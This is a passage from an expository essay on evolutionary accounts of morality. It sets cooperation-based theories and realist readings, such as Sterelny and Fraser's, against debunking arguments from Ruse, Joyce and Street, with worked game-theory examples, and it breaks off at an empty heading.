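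The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban agree that cooperation explains much moral behaviour, but they think moral judgment helps bystanders choose sides when two people quarrel. A moral rule gives all the bystanders the same signal about which side to take. A rule about food or dress could do this as well as a rule against theft, if everyone knew it. If they are right, societies need some moral rules for taking sides but have much less reason to arrive at the same ones.

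### Why harm and purity are not separate domains

Haidt and Jesse Graham proposed that morality has five foundations: care (which concerns harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Curry's list omits care and purity because neither is tied to a specific type of cooperation.

Curry and colleagues accept that people care about harm, but argue that every kind of cooperation is a pattern of benefits and harms, and that whether a harm is right depends on the pattern. People condemn murder because it breaks an implicit agreement not to use force, but they often approve of punishment and self-defence, which also hurt someone. Coughing in public without covering your mouth is a moral matter because it puts other people at risk, while avoiding rotten fruit is not. Incest and poor hygiene may both cause disgust, but they create different problems for other people.

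They also cite questionnaire studies. On a standard index, where a score of 0.9 counts as an acceptable fit, the five-foundation model scored between 0.68 and 0.88 in studies in Italy, New Zealand, Korea, Sweden and Turkey. Their own questionnaire, which they first gave to 1,392 British adults, supported seven separate domains. But this method detects values that some people endorse more strongly than others. If everyone condemned cruelty equally strongly, the method would not identify it as a separate domain, however important it was.

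Game theory does not rule out the missing foundations either. Avataneo, Norman and Persico represent each of Haidt's five foundations as a change to the payoffs in a two-player game, and find that all five can be evolutionarily stable, although not all leave the players better off. Fitouchi, André and Baumard, in *Moral disciplining*, defend the cooperative view by arguing that people condemn lust, gluttony and drunkenness because they think these weaken the self-control that cooperation requires. Curry's own research group, The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab, lists purity, sympathy, honesty and liberty as values it has yet to explain, and asks whether there might be more to morality than cooperation.

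### Fairness through the choice of partners

Bill could keep up his lopsided bargain because Rose had nobody else to trade with. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that our ancestors could usually find another partner, and that people became fair because they were competing to be chosen as partners.

They illustrate this with the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus*, which eats parasites off larger fish but can cheat by eating their mucus. A client that notices the cheating leaves for another cleaner. It doesn't need to punish the cheater, which has already lost a client. In experiments, cleaners cheated less when another potential client was present.

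If other traders will give Rose a cap every time, she can get 2 a round from them, so she has no reason to accept 1.3 from Bill. He has to match their terms or lose her. Being a tougher bargainer than Rose does not help him, because she can leave before they start to haggle. In the model that Baumard and colleagues describe, people with the same opportunities elsewhere end up with the same return on what they contribute.

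This leads to shares in proportion to contributions. Suppose two people gain 8 units of food from a hunt in which one works for three hours and the other for one. The proportional shares are 6 and 2. If they took 4 each, the first hunter would do better to find three one-hour jobs that each brought in 4. People with rare talents can also expect larger shares, because other partners would want to work with them.

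Anthropologists have observed hunter-gatherers choosing partners in this way. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, people often move to another camp after a quarrel. Among the Chenchu of India, a man known to be selfish or aggressive may find that no group will have him for long. In computer simulations, fair offers also emerged once individuals could choose their partners.

However, Baumard and colleagues accept that if people cannot leave, a power struggle is likely to decide who gets what. Partner choice therefore gives little reason to expect fairness between a master and a slave. Defenders of the theory could say that a sense of fairness evolved among people who were free to move and survived in societies where many are not. Partner choice would then explain where that sense came from better than it explains the rules of those societies.

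### From a good reputation to a moral sense

People could compete for partners without any moral feelings. A clever sociopath can be generous when it helps him and cheat when nobody is looking. To explain why most people are not like this, Baumard and colleagues imagine a choice between two partners who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests because it benefits him, while Ann does so because she thinks they matter. Ann is the better choice because Bob will cheat when he thinks he can get away with it.

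Bob's difficulty is that people are good at detecting motives. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought better of an administrator who chose the boy quickly than of one who chose him after long thought. Bob also has to work out each time whether cheating is safe, and a single mistake can ruin his reputation with everyone who hears about it. Baumard and colleagues conclude that being moral may be the most efficient way to seem moral.

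They therefore propose that evolution took two steps. First, partner choice gave even selfish people a reason to share fairly. Then, once people were competing to be trusted, selection favoured those who cared about fairness for its own sake. The second step depends on how well people can tell Ann from Bob. In one study, 122 secondary school students guessed how generous their classmates had been in an anonymous game. They did better than chance, but someone like Bob, if careful, might still have fooled many of them.

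Competition for partners also favours a morality that opposes sacrificing individuals for the greater good, because few people would choose a partner who was ready to sacrifice them. Helping people who can give nothing back is harder to explain. Baumard and colleagues compare it to mutual insurance, in which everyone pays and only the unlucky collect, but everyone can expect to benefit on average. In *From partner choice to equity*, Warneken finds their general approach convincing but objects that human fairness often overrides merit in order to help the needy. The insurance comparison answers this objection only where the helper might one day need similar help.

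### A product of the parties' gains

André, Debove and colleagues (2022), in *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, develop partner choice into a theory of all moral judgment. They call it contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that bases morality on what people would agree to. They think evolution shaped people to judge as if everyone had signed a contract, although nobody did.

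In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) argues that people benefit from being known as partners whom nobody regrets working with, so in every interaction they have to weigh what they could grab now against the damage to their reputation. In André and colleagues' two-player model, evolution leads the players to the outcome with the largest Nash product. This is one player's gain multiplied by the other's, where each gain is what the player gets minus what they would have had without an agreement. André and colleagues propose that the moral sense finds this outcome and leads people to condemn those who depart from it.

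Suppose two foragers can collect 12 baskets of fruit together, but only 2 each if they work alone. If one takes x baskets, the other gets 12 − x, and the Nash product is (x − 2)(10 − x).

| Division | Gains over working alone | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| 7 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 15 |
| 8 and 4 | 6 and 2 | 12 |
| 10 and 2 | 8 and 0 | 0 |

The total is 12 baskets in every case, so a rule that maximised the total would not favour any of these divisions. The product is largest for the equal split, because two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Moving from 7 and 5 to 6 and 6 reduces one forager's gain by a fifth but increases the other's by a third. The generalised version that André and colleagues use can give the parties' gains different weights. When the weights are equal and both parties would have the same amount without an agreement,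 they should split the fruit equally.

The product is zero if either party gains nothing, which fits the idea that everyone who takes part deserves some benefit. The theory also offers an explanation of the sense of duty. According to André and colleagues, people work out what is right by asking what an observer would think, whether or not anyone is watching. A person who cheats because nobody will find out may still believe that cheating is wrong.

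Curry's universal core is a list of rules, whereas André's is a single way of reaching judgments about property, family, punishment and everything else. Those judgments can differ between societies because their circumstances differ. This makes André's theory simpler than Curry's but harder to test, since a researcher has to know what each party stood to gain before predicting what people will judge fair. Extending a game between two players to the whole of morality is also a large step.

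The British economist Ken Binmore has a related theory that societies use norms of fairness to choose among the many social arrangements that are stable and efficient. As Le Pargneux describes it, people who judge what is fair are unconsciously working out what they would agree to if they were about to swap places at random. Binmore thinks all human beings reason this way. But they also have to compare one person's gains with another's, and they learn how from their culture, which may reflect who held power in the past. As with the parameters of moral grammar, people could share the method and still disagree about what is fair.

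### From pairs of foragers to whole groups

Partner choice explains more easily why two people deal fairly with each other than why they enforce rules on behalf of strangers. The psychologist Michael Tomasello uses a two-stage history to explain how people went from dealing fairly with partners to enforcing such rules.

In the first stage, perhaps 400,000 years ago, early humans could no longer find enough food alone and began to forage in pairs. Each had a reason to care about the other's welfare, because a hungry or injured partner was no use. They had to agree on a goal and divide the work, so that one might drive an animal while the other speared it. Both understood what each role required of whoever filled it, and they could swap roles. Tomasello thinks this taught people to see their partners as equals, subject to the same standards and deserving a share of the catch. If one partner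 slacked, the other could protest, and the slacker would accept that the protest was fair. These obligations held only between the partners.

Experiments give this stage some support. Tomasello and colleagues found that young children shared rewards more equally when they had worked together to get them, while chimpanzees did not.

The second stage began perhaps 150,000 years ago, as groups grew larger and competed with one another. People now depended on members of their group whom they barely knew and could recognise only by shared customs. The standards that partners had applied to each other now applied to everyone in the group. Bystanders enforced them, and children learned them as the right way to behave, without having agreed to them.

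The dates and the order of events are hard to check because promises between hunters leave no physical trace. But the account implies that a common core is most likely to be found in rules that grew out of working in pairs, such as sharing the catch with whoever helped. These rules should be much the same everywhere, while norms that mark people as members of one group should vary more. People may not apply either kind to outsiders.

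## The realist reading: moral facts as facts about cooperation

An error theorist can accept that people everywhere praise loyalty and condemn theft because doing so helps them cooperate. A realist who agrees must also claim that some of these judgments are true and explain what makes them true. Sterelny and Fraser think facts about which norms and practices support stable cooperation make them true.

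### From useful norms to true ones

Some social arrangements keep cooperation going and others ruin it, and a group can be wrong about which is which. Suppose the families in a village believe they can all graze as many goats as they like on the common pasture. If the pasture cannot feed that many goats, the grass will disappear whatever the villagers think. Sterelny and Fraser point to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified general conditions that make such collective problems easier to solve.

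They then argue that moral thinking evolved partly to detect facts of this kind. They agree with Baumard that people gain from being chosen as partners, but they add a second pressure. As human groups became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question about work, property and family duties as it came up. They came to rely on regular patterns of behaviour, made plans around them and resented anyone who broke them, and so the patterns became norms. These patterns reflected, however imperfectly, the conditions in which groups worked well. Natural selection therefore favoured people who could recognise what makes cooperation work.

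For Sterelny and Fraser, a moral maxim is true if it belongs to a near-optimal package of norms. If a group adopted such a package, it would help produce large benefits from cooperation and share them out well enough to keep the arrangement stable. Sterelny and Fraser do not try to match each norm with a particular obstacle to cooperation, because one norm usually affects many choices. A good norm only has to give decent results across a wide range of situations, not the best result every time. It does this partly by giving other people reasons to keep cooperating with whoever follows it.

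On this definition, moral truth is stance-independent. A society's rule forbidding men and women to talk to each other is false if it prevents valuable cooperation and no near-optimal package for that society includes it, even if everyone there believes the rule is right. The best package varies from group to group, and a single group may have several near-optimal ones, so there need not be one complete set of moral truths.

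A rule would be true for every society only if it belonged to a near-optimal package for each. Sterelny and Fraser's best candidates are rules against cruelty and against inflicting severe pain for fun, which they expect to find in most packages. When a reader of their article suggested that some good packages might permit cruelty, they granted that this was not hard to imagine. A norm of enjoying the suffering of bullies and freeloaders, for instance, might motivate people to punish them.

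### What ancient sky-watchers got right

Sterelny and Fraser think that many everyday ways of thinking fall somewhere between being confirmed by science and being exposed as mistakes. Their main example is the astronomy of the Mediterranean world around AD 200. Almost all the general beliefs people held about the sky were false. They counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, and many believed in astrology. Yet they could identify the same stars night after night and knew that tides are higher at a full moon. They used this knowledge to navigate, tell the time and keep calendars.

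They succeeded because their beliefs depended on what the sky was like. If the length of the day had varied differently with the seasons, they would have noticed. Witch-hunters' beliefs did not depend on the world in this way. Killing supposed witches did not prevent crop failure or plague. Even if the killings drew the survivors together, they would have done so just as well had the killers believed their victims were alien zombies.

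Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs are more like the astronomy than the witch-hunting. Someone who believes that cruelty is wrong because a god forbids it may be mistaken about the god but right about cruelty. People can also recognise unfair treatment without being able to state a principle, much as sky-watchers recognised stars. They can detect moral facts without knowing what moral facts are. Linnaeus and his successors sorted plants and animals into species and families fairly reliably before anyone had a good theory of why their methods worked.

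Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication, because people use moral norms to show which group they belong to and to coordinate with one another, as well as to detect facts about cooperation. A norm can signal membership or help people coordinate without being true. People learn their moral views mixed up with myths, mistaken ideas about purity and health, and rules that suit the powerful. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral thinking may have tracked cooperation better among early foragers, who lived in small and fairly equal groups, than in the first states, where elites had far more control.

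The comparison with astronomy assumes that moral judgments are about cooperation. Philosophers dispute this, whereas nobody doubts that ancient astronomers were looking at the sky. We can separate the astronomers' true beliefs from their false ones because we know what the stars are. To separate true moral beliefs from false ones in the same way, we would already have to accept Sterelny and Fraser's account of what moral facts are.

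### Harman's objection

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts explain nothing about why people hold moral beliefs. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the best explanation of that thought includes a proton. But suppose you see some youths setting fire to a cat and judge that the act is wrong. To explain your judgment, we need to mention the cat, the fire, your upbringing and your psychology. Adding that the act really was wrong does not seem to help. *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* (Millum 2008) sums up Harman's conclusion that people would make the same moral judgments whether or not there were any moral facts.

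Evolution seems to strengthen the objection. If natural selection gave people moral beliefs because those beliefs helped them cooperate, a sceptic can explain the beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. Sharon Street develops this argument into a dilemma for realists.

Sterelny and Fraser answer that moral facts can help explain moral beliefs if they are facts about cooperation. In Harman's example, you judge the cruelty wrong partly because you grew up among people who condemn cruelty. If they condemn it partly because norms against cruelty support cooperation, then the fact that makes cruelty wrong helps explain their condemnation, and through it your judgment. As a test, Sterelny and Fraser imagine that human beings could cooperate only if most people supported cruel punishments. They conjecture that people would then feel differently about cruelty, which would mean that our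 moral beliefs depend on the facts about cooperation.

They describe three ways those facts could shape what people believe. One is through emotions. A child who shares a toy sees that the other child is pleased, feels pleased as well, and notices the feeling, which makes a norm of sharing easier to learn. Because selection has long favoured emotions that support cooperation, people tend to be repelled by behaviour that good norms would forbid.

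People can also learn by watching how others live. Where groups follow different norms, anyone can see whose neighbours help one another and whose lives are full of feuds. Parents draw on the same knowledge when they ask a child, "What if everyone did that?" People can know that moral norms help them live together and still follow them. Religion, as some evolutionary theorists explain it, is different, because belief in watchful gods makes people behave well only as long as they do not see that this is what the belief is for.

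The third way is competition between communities. Groups whose norms keep the peace and restrain selfishness tend to do better than others, so their norms spread even if nobody understands why they work.

None of these processes guarantees true beliefs. But Sterelny and Fraser's argument requires only that true and false moral beliefs have systematically different histories, with prejudice and the interests of the powerful explaining more of the false ones. They think the decline of public cruelty fits this pattern. They argue that people no longer treat executions as entertainment partly because people accepted a norm against cruelty, and that people accepted the norm because it is true. But they offer no historical evidence that the norm's truth explains its acceptance, and there are other possible explanations. For example, people may have found it easier to sympathise with strangers as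 they became richer and safer.

### True beliefs as a fuel for success

Sterelny and Fraser's positive argument is that true moral beliefs help people get what they want. A map's accuracy helps explain why a traveller can use it to reach many different destinations. If true moral beliefs help people in a similar range of projects, their truth would help explain that success. Sterelny and Fraser call such beliefs a "fuel for success".

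In their first example, people who understand fair dealing can choose better partners and are more likely to be good partners themselves. This is useful even where local norms are bad, because a trustworthy person is worth finding in a society full of cheats. In their second, people can improve the small groups in which they spend most of their lives, such as families, clubs and workplaces. A few people who keep their word and stand up to freeloaders can make an office a much better place to work, even if they have no effect on the wider society.

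However, people also have strong reasons to share their neighbours' moral mistakes. Someone who ignores a rule against contact between men and women will seem strange and unpredictable, and their neighbours may condemn them just for believing the rule is wrong. Ancient sky-watchers faced much less pressure of this kind. Sterelny and Fraser therefore claim only that true moral beliefs are often beneficial, not that they automatically are.

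This argument makes a good case that knowing what supports cooperation is useful. But a con artist also needs to know who is trustworthy and what makes people trust each other, and may understand both very well without making any moral judgment. We can count this knowledge as moral knowledge only if we accept that moral facts are facts about cooperation.

### Millum's rival explanation

Millum thinks that biology can explain the same successes without moral facts. His argument, published before Sterelny and Fraser's article, was directed at three earlier realists, Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton. They had replied to Harman that moral facts best explain some events. Brink's example is the unrest in South Africa under apartheid. We could explain it by listing particular laws and economic restrictions, but an equally oppressive system with different details would also have led to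 unrest, so Brink concludes that racial oppression is the better explanation.

Millum agrees that the explanation should not depend on the details, but he thinks a non-moral fact can explain the same thing. He calls an arrangement a "mutually advantageous combination" if it gives everyone involved enough to make continued cooperation worthwhile. Apartheid was not such an arrangement, because it required cooperation from people who did not benefit. We should expect people in that position to resist, whatever form the system takes. If natural selection gave people some ability to recognise mutually advantageous arrangements, this also helps explain why they judge them good.

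A realist might reply that Millum has simply discovered what moral facts are. He answers that his facts leave too many moral questions open, and he illustrates this with a lopsided prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 15 | A 0, B 20 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 10 |

When both cooperate, B gets five times as much as A. By the formula for repeated play, A has reason to cooperate if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), and B has reason to if it is at least (20 − 15)/(20 − 10). Both thresholds equal one half, so the unequal terms do not make A any less willing to cooperate than B.

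If A and B are almost certain to keep meeting, they could also sustain any other division of the 18 points that gives A more than 1 and B more than 10. The facts about mutual advantage give them a reason to cooperate, but do not determine which of these divisions is right. Millum points out that egalitarian hunter-gatherer bands and feudal societies can both be mutually advantageous in this sense.

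Millum considers two replies. Moral facts might be vague at the edges, as facts about health are, or each society might have its own way of expressing the same values, as different funeral customs can all express respect for the dead. He thinks the range of possibilities is too wide for either reply to work. Mutual advantage is compatible with equality or great inequality, retribution or forgiveness, and strict or liberal sexual morals. Most moral disputes are about where to settle between these extremes, so facts that allow both extremes would resolve very few of them.

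Sterelny and Fraser have a partial answer, because they require the benefits of cooperation to be large and "appropriately distributed". If "appropriately" means only that nearly everyone has enough reason to go on cooperating, B's lopsided terms may meet this requirement. If it means that the shares must be fair in some stronger sense, we cannot work out what fairness is from the facts about stability. A realist could borrow a formula for fair shares, such as André's Nash product, but would then have to explain why the division that evolution led people to favour is the right one.

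Sterelny and Fraser could also accept Millum's conclusion about distribution and still defend a more modest realism. They already allow for several near-optimal packages of rules, so they could say that the rules found in all of them are true and that many other moral questions have no single answer. On this view, there would be moral truths about cheating and cruelty, but fewer about inequality or sexual morals.

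### Well-being and moral progress

Andrés Luco, another defender of naturalist realism, builds a standard of fairness into the moral facts. He identifies them with facts about what impartially promotes well-being among people in a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A feudal arrangement that benefits the peasants a little and the lord a lot might be stable, but it would probably fail this standard, because an impartial judge would not give the lord's well-being extra weight.

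Luco uses these facts to explain moral progress. He proposes that they can help cause progressive social changes, and thinks this fits research on how moral thinking evolved and how mass political movements work. Slavery, for example, fails his test because it sacrifices enslaved people's well-being to benefit their owners. On a view like his, the movement against slavery may have succeeded partly because slavery really was unjust.

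Millum could explain the resistance more simply, without mentioning impartiality, by saying that enslaved people resisted because slavery was terrible for them. He sets two requirements for any theory of this kind: the best explanation of some event must depend on the facts that the theory calls moral, and those facts must be specific enough to answer moral questions. Luco's facts meet the second requirement better than Sterelny and Fraser's do. But it is harder to show that Luco's facts meet the first, since a historian may need to know only whom slavery harmed, and how badly, to explain the resistance.

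### Cooperation as adaptation

In a 2023 dissertation, Frederico Carvalho, a philosopher in Lisbon, also identifies moral facts with facts about cooperation, but he regards these as facts about evolutionary adaptation. This gives him a direct answer to Street, because our moral capacities would then have evolved in response to the facts that make moral beliefs true. He concedes that a realism based on cooperation still faces difficult challenges.

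Evolutionary success and moral goodness seem to be different things. Bloomfield (2023), in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, recalls that in 1903 Moore attacked Herbert Spencer for equating "better" with "more evolved". Most naturalist realists since then have avoided linking morality so directly to biology. When Sterelny and Fraser, who are among the more cautious, say that true moral beliefs bring success, they mean that these beliefs advance people's interests, which is not always the same as having more descendants.

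Faria and Campos (2021), in *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law*, argue more boldly that moral rules which help a group survive and reproduce are likely to reflect objective moral truths. They compare the mind to the immune system, which has some built-in defences but also produces new antibodies and multiplies the ones that work. In the same way, they argue, people invent new norms, and groups with successful norms spread. This could explain why moral rules change much faster than genes.

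Their own evidence shows the problem with treating adaptive rules as true. The Nuer and the Dinka are neighbouring African peoples who were genetically similar and lived in the same environment. Nuer marriage customs enabled the Nuer to raise larger fighting forces, and they expanded into Dinka territory. This is good evidence that norms affect which groups grow. But if we infer moral truth from such success, we have to count the customs' role in helping one people overrun another in their favour. Sterelny and Fraser face a milder form of the same problem, because competition between communities is one of their three routes to moral knowledge.

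### Pinker's two supports for morality

In a 2008 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, the psychologist Steven Pinker made a more popular argument that does not depend on how morality evolved. He thinks two features of the world would push any rational creature towards morality if it wanted to survive and lived among others.

The first is that much of life is a non-zero-sum game. Two neighbours, for example, are both better off if they share their surplus food and rescue each other's children than if neither does. Pinker points out that this would be just as true for any other creatures who could help and harm one another, so it is not a quirk of the human brain.

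The second is the interchangeability of viewpoints. If you are standing on my foot and I want to persuade you to move, I cannot expect you to accept that my pain matters simply because it is mine. I have to give a reason that you could also use if I were standing on your foot. Pinker finds this idea in the Golden Rule, Kant and Rawls. He derives a diluted form of moral realism from the two features, in which morality consists of a few "if-then" truths rather than a list of commandments written into the universe.

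The first feature gives people a reason to want an agreement, but each may still gain by breaking it. The second is supposed to rule out special treatment for oneself, but it works best between people who need to persuade each other. Pinker himself makes an exception for a galactic overlord, and a slave owner with enough guns may not need to persuade anyone either.

Even people who do have to give reasons can satisfy Pinker's condition too easily. A feudal lord can say that lords should get more than peasants, and agree that he would deserve less if he were a peasant. This rule is general and makes no exception for him personally. To exclude it, Pinker would have to follow Rawls and ask the lord to choose rules without knowing whether he would be a lord or a peasant, but the lord could refuse without contradicting himself.

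## The anti-realist reading: evolution explains moral belief without moral facts

Sterelny and Fraser need moral facts to be part of the reason people came to hold moral beliefs. Other philosophers accept much the same history but argue that it would explain those beliefs just as well if there were no moral facts. This is called an evolutionary debunking argument, because it explains our moral beliefs in a way that removes our reason to think them objectively true. Its defenders can accept that morality has a universal core. They can agree, for example, that people everywhere condemn someone who betrays a helpful friend, and say that evolution explains why.

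### Morality as a useful illusion

The philosopher Michael Ruse and Edward O. Wilson, a biologist who studied social behaviour in animals, put the argument bluntly in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986). They claim that people function better if they are "deceived by their genes" into thinking that an objective morality binds everyone. Someone who helps others because they believe it is right gets on better in a group than someone who works out the advantage each time.

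Ruse and Wilson's clearest example is the ban on sex between brothers and sisters. The children of such couples are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, but most societies condemned sibling incest without knowing this. Ruse and Wilson think natural selection reduced the danger by giving people an inhibition. Children who live closely together until they are about six rarely form strong sexual bonds later, and societies turned the resulting distaste into a taboo. Unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim also showed the inhibition, although later researchers have questioned how strong it was. If this account is right, it explains why people believe sibling incest is wrong without assuming that it is wrong.

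Ruse and Wilson think all of morality is like this. They argue that we would make the same moral judgments even if there were no objective moral truths, so such truths are redundant. This is close to Harman's objection, with natural selection as the explanation for our judgments. They add that an intelligent species with a different evolutionary history might feel certain that cannibalism or killing one's parents was right.

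They don't expect human societies to differ that much, because people inherit similar mental biases. In their view, morality is relative to the species but not to the individual. They therefore accept most of the argument from shared psychology but reject its last step, because they see no reason to think that a moral core that comes from the design of one species is true for any other.

Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, answers the objection that evolution also gave us the ability to notice a speeding train, yet nobody concludes that the train is an illusion. Ruse thinks spiritualism is a better comparison. During the First World War, many bereaved families went to spiritualists and heard comforting messages said to come from dead soldiers. Some soldiers reported dead were in fact alive, so any messages their families had already heard could not have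 come from the dead. Once we understand how grief led people to hear these messages, we no longer need to suppose that the dead were speaking.

But explaining the messages only stops them from counting as evidence. Our confidence that the dead were silent is based on other things we know, such as the cases of soldiers who turned up alive. Ruse needs a similar independent reason to think that there are no moral facts.

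Ruse argues against objective morality by imagining a different morality from ours. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, hated the Russians, knew that they hated him and, as Ruse tells it, felt morally obliged to hate them. Human beings might likewise have evolved to think that everyone has a duty to hate their neighbours. They could still have kept the peace, because each would have expected the others to retaliate. If there is an objective morality, it might be this one, and we might never find out. But Ruse thinks an objective morality must be something decent people could discover if they worked at it. Since evolution could have left us completely deceived, he concludes that no such morality exists.

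This conclusion is too strong. A realist can deny that moral truths must be discoverable, and the possibility that we are deceived does not show that we are. Ruse's example is better evidence that we might not know the moral truth than that there is none.

### Why moral demands seem to come from outside

Ruse also has to explain why people experience morality as objective. He suggests that morality would soon collapse if people thought it was only a matter of feeling. If you steal my money, I think you have really done wrong, not just something I dislike, and this gives me the authority to criticise you. Ruse doubts that his article will change how people experience morality, and he quotes Hume, whose sceptical worries seemed ridiculous to him after dinner and a game of backgammon.

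The philosopher Kyle Stanford asks why evolution would have needed to make morality seem objective. Parents look after their children and hungry people look for food because they have strong desires to do so. Natural selection could have given people an equally strong desire to cooperate without making cooperation seem like a demand from outside.

In a 2018 article, Stanford contrasts our attitudes to ice cream and to Nazis. If you like a flavour of ice cream, you probably don't mind if other people dislike it, and you see no reason to keep eating it if your taste changes. But if you think it is wrong to join the Nazis, you think it would be wrong even if you wanted to join, and you expect everyone else to refuse too. Stanford calls this "externalizing" a moral demand.

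He proposes that it evolved because it helps cooperators find each other and avoid exploitation. A person who merely enjoys sharing might keep sharing with freeloaders, but someone who thinks everyone must share will also check whether others do and avoid those who don't. Because this attitude makes people both cooperative and choosy about partners, they can take up a new cooperative norm without becoming easy to exploit.

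The exchange of caps shows why choosing partners matters. If people meet at random, those who keep their caps do better than those who give. But suppose that a share *r* of meetings bring together people of the same type, while the rest are random. In the meetings between people of the same type, givers get 2 each and keepers get 1, so givers are 1 ahead. In the random ones they are 1 behind, because keeping earns 1 more than giving against any given partner. Givers do better overall if

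*r* − (1 − *r*) > 0, which simplifies to *r* > 1/2.

Some evidence fits Stanford's proposal. Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that people wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them on an issue if they saw the issue as moral. This suggests that people use moral views to choose company, but it does not show that externalizing evolved for that purpose.

If Stanford is right, moral demands would seem to come from outside us whether or not they did, so realists could not treat this impression as evidence for their view. But the hypothesis is only about the impression, so it leaves open whether there are moral facts.

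### Joyce's pill

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce reaches a more cautious conclusion than Ruse. He thinks humans have an innate moral sense, which helped our ancestors cooperate by strengthening their resolve. Someone who knows that honesty is in their long-term interest may still be tempted to cheat today, but believing that cheating is forbidden makes it harder to rationalize. That belief would have had this effect whether or not anything really was forbidden, so natural selection would have given us moral beliefs even if none of them were true.

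Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Suppose you discover that you hold this belief only because someone once slipped you the pill. The belief is true, but you should stop relying on it until you find some evidence, because the pill would have given it to you whatever had happened at Waterloo. Joyce thinks natural selection is like the pill, because it would have given us moral beliefs whether or not there were moral facts.

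This doesn't make every evolved belief suspect. Suppose evolution also gave people the belief that one plus one is two. Joyce imagines someone fleeing three lions who sees two give up and decides it is safe to slow down. This mistake is likely to be fatal, but only because one lion is still there. We cannot explain why correct arithmetic is useful without assuming that it is correct, but Joyce thinks we can explain why moral beliefs are useful without assuming that any of them are true.

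The comparison with the pill depends on that last claim. Sterelny and Fraser would reject it, because they think being right about cooperation was part of what made moral beliefs useful.

### False, unjustified or dependent on us

Ruse thinks that betraying a friend is not objectively wrong, whereas Joyce's argument from evolution shows at most that we are not justified in believing that it is. The belief could still be true, just as a stopped clock may happen to show the right time, but once you know the clock has stopped, you can't learn the time from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "nihilism" for the view that there are no moral truths and "scepticism" for the view that we cannot know them.

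Joyce is an error theorist, so he thinks moral claims are false or at least untrue, but he needs other arguments to show this. *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (Jaquet, 2025) discusses three from Joyce's book *Morality: From Error to Fiction*. One appeals to naturalism and, according to Jaquet, assumes that the world contains only physical facts. Another holds that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs, and the third that moral facts would require a kind of responsibility that nobody has. Jaquet finds none of them persuasive. The unreliability argument is the closest to the pill example, and even if it succeeded, there could still be moral facts that we had no way of knowing.

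We can also keep our moral beliefs and give up realism. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes the arguments of both Joyce and Sharon Street as conditional claims that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. Someone who is sure that many of those beliefs are justified can infer that realism is false. Street (2006) uses the argument this way in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. As a constructivist, she thinks we do have reason to care for our children, but that our attitudes make this true.

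Street argues against realism about value in general, which includes moral realism. She claims that natural selection strongly shaped what people value, and asks realists how this influence relates to the truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were right. If they say selection led us towards the truth, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one explains the same facts better.

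### How selection shaped what people value

Street begins with judgments people make in many times and cultures. They think they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return good treatment. They admire altruists and shun or punish people who harm them on purpose.

The judgments common among humans are the ones we would expect if natural selection had shaped them. People could in principle have held the opposite judgments, but a creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would run off cliffs and kill its own young, leaving few descendants to share its values.

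Street thinks that our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than inheriting beliefs. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may feel drawn to help another that has groomed it. Human beings later became able to put such feelings into words, question them and sometimes reject them. But Street argues that if the tendencies had been different, our considered judgments would have been too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. If human beings had evolved in a similar way, they would probably have a different view of infanticide.

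Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and argues only that her conclusion follows if they are roughly right. Evidence for an innate moral core would strengthen her case, because the more a shared psychological design fixes what people judge to be right, the more those judgments depend on natural selection. Realists who use that design as evidence for moral truth therefore also supply Street's first premise.

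A cultural origin for the core would not help realists much either. Street says the same dilemma arises for any influence that has extensively shaped our values, if the best explanation of that influence does not involve independent moral truths. If people invented property rules because they prevented fights, as Curry and colleagues suggest for some moral rules, she could raise the same dilemma about those rules.

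### If selection had nothing to do with the truth

A realist might say that moral truths are unrelated to natural selection. Street replies that, on this view, letting evolution shape our moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. You might arrive, but only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where you want to go.

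If selection settled our answers to basic questions of value without regard to the truth, we would need a lot of luck to get them right. Suppose there were only six such questions, each with two possible answers that were equally likely to be true. The chance of getting all six right would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Street thinks that the range of possible values is vast, which would make success much less likely. Realists have since disputed whether moral truths could have been different, as these odds assume.

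A better reply is that people can reason, and perhaps reflection corrects for evolution's influence on their moral beliefs. Many people now believe that they should help strangers far away, or that all human beings have equal dignity, and it is hard to see how these beliefs would have helped anyone reproduce.

Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but denies that it gives us an independent way to check those values, because we always test some value judgments against others. Someone who concludes that distant strangers matter, for example, may start from the belief that suffering is bad and that distance makes no difference to how bad it is. If selection made our starting judgments unreliable, testing them against each other might make them more consistent without making them any truer.

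### If selection led us towards the truth

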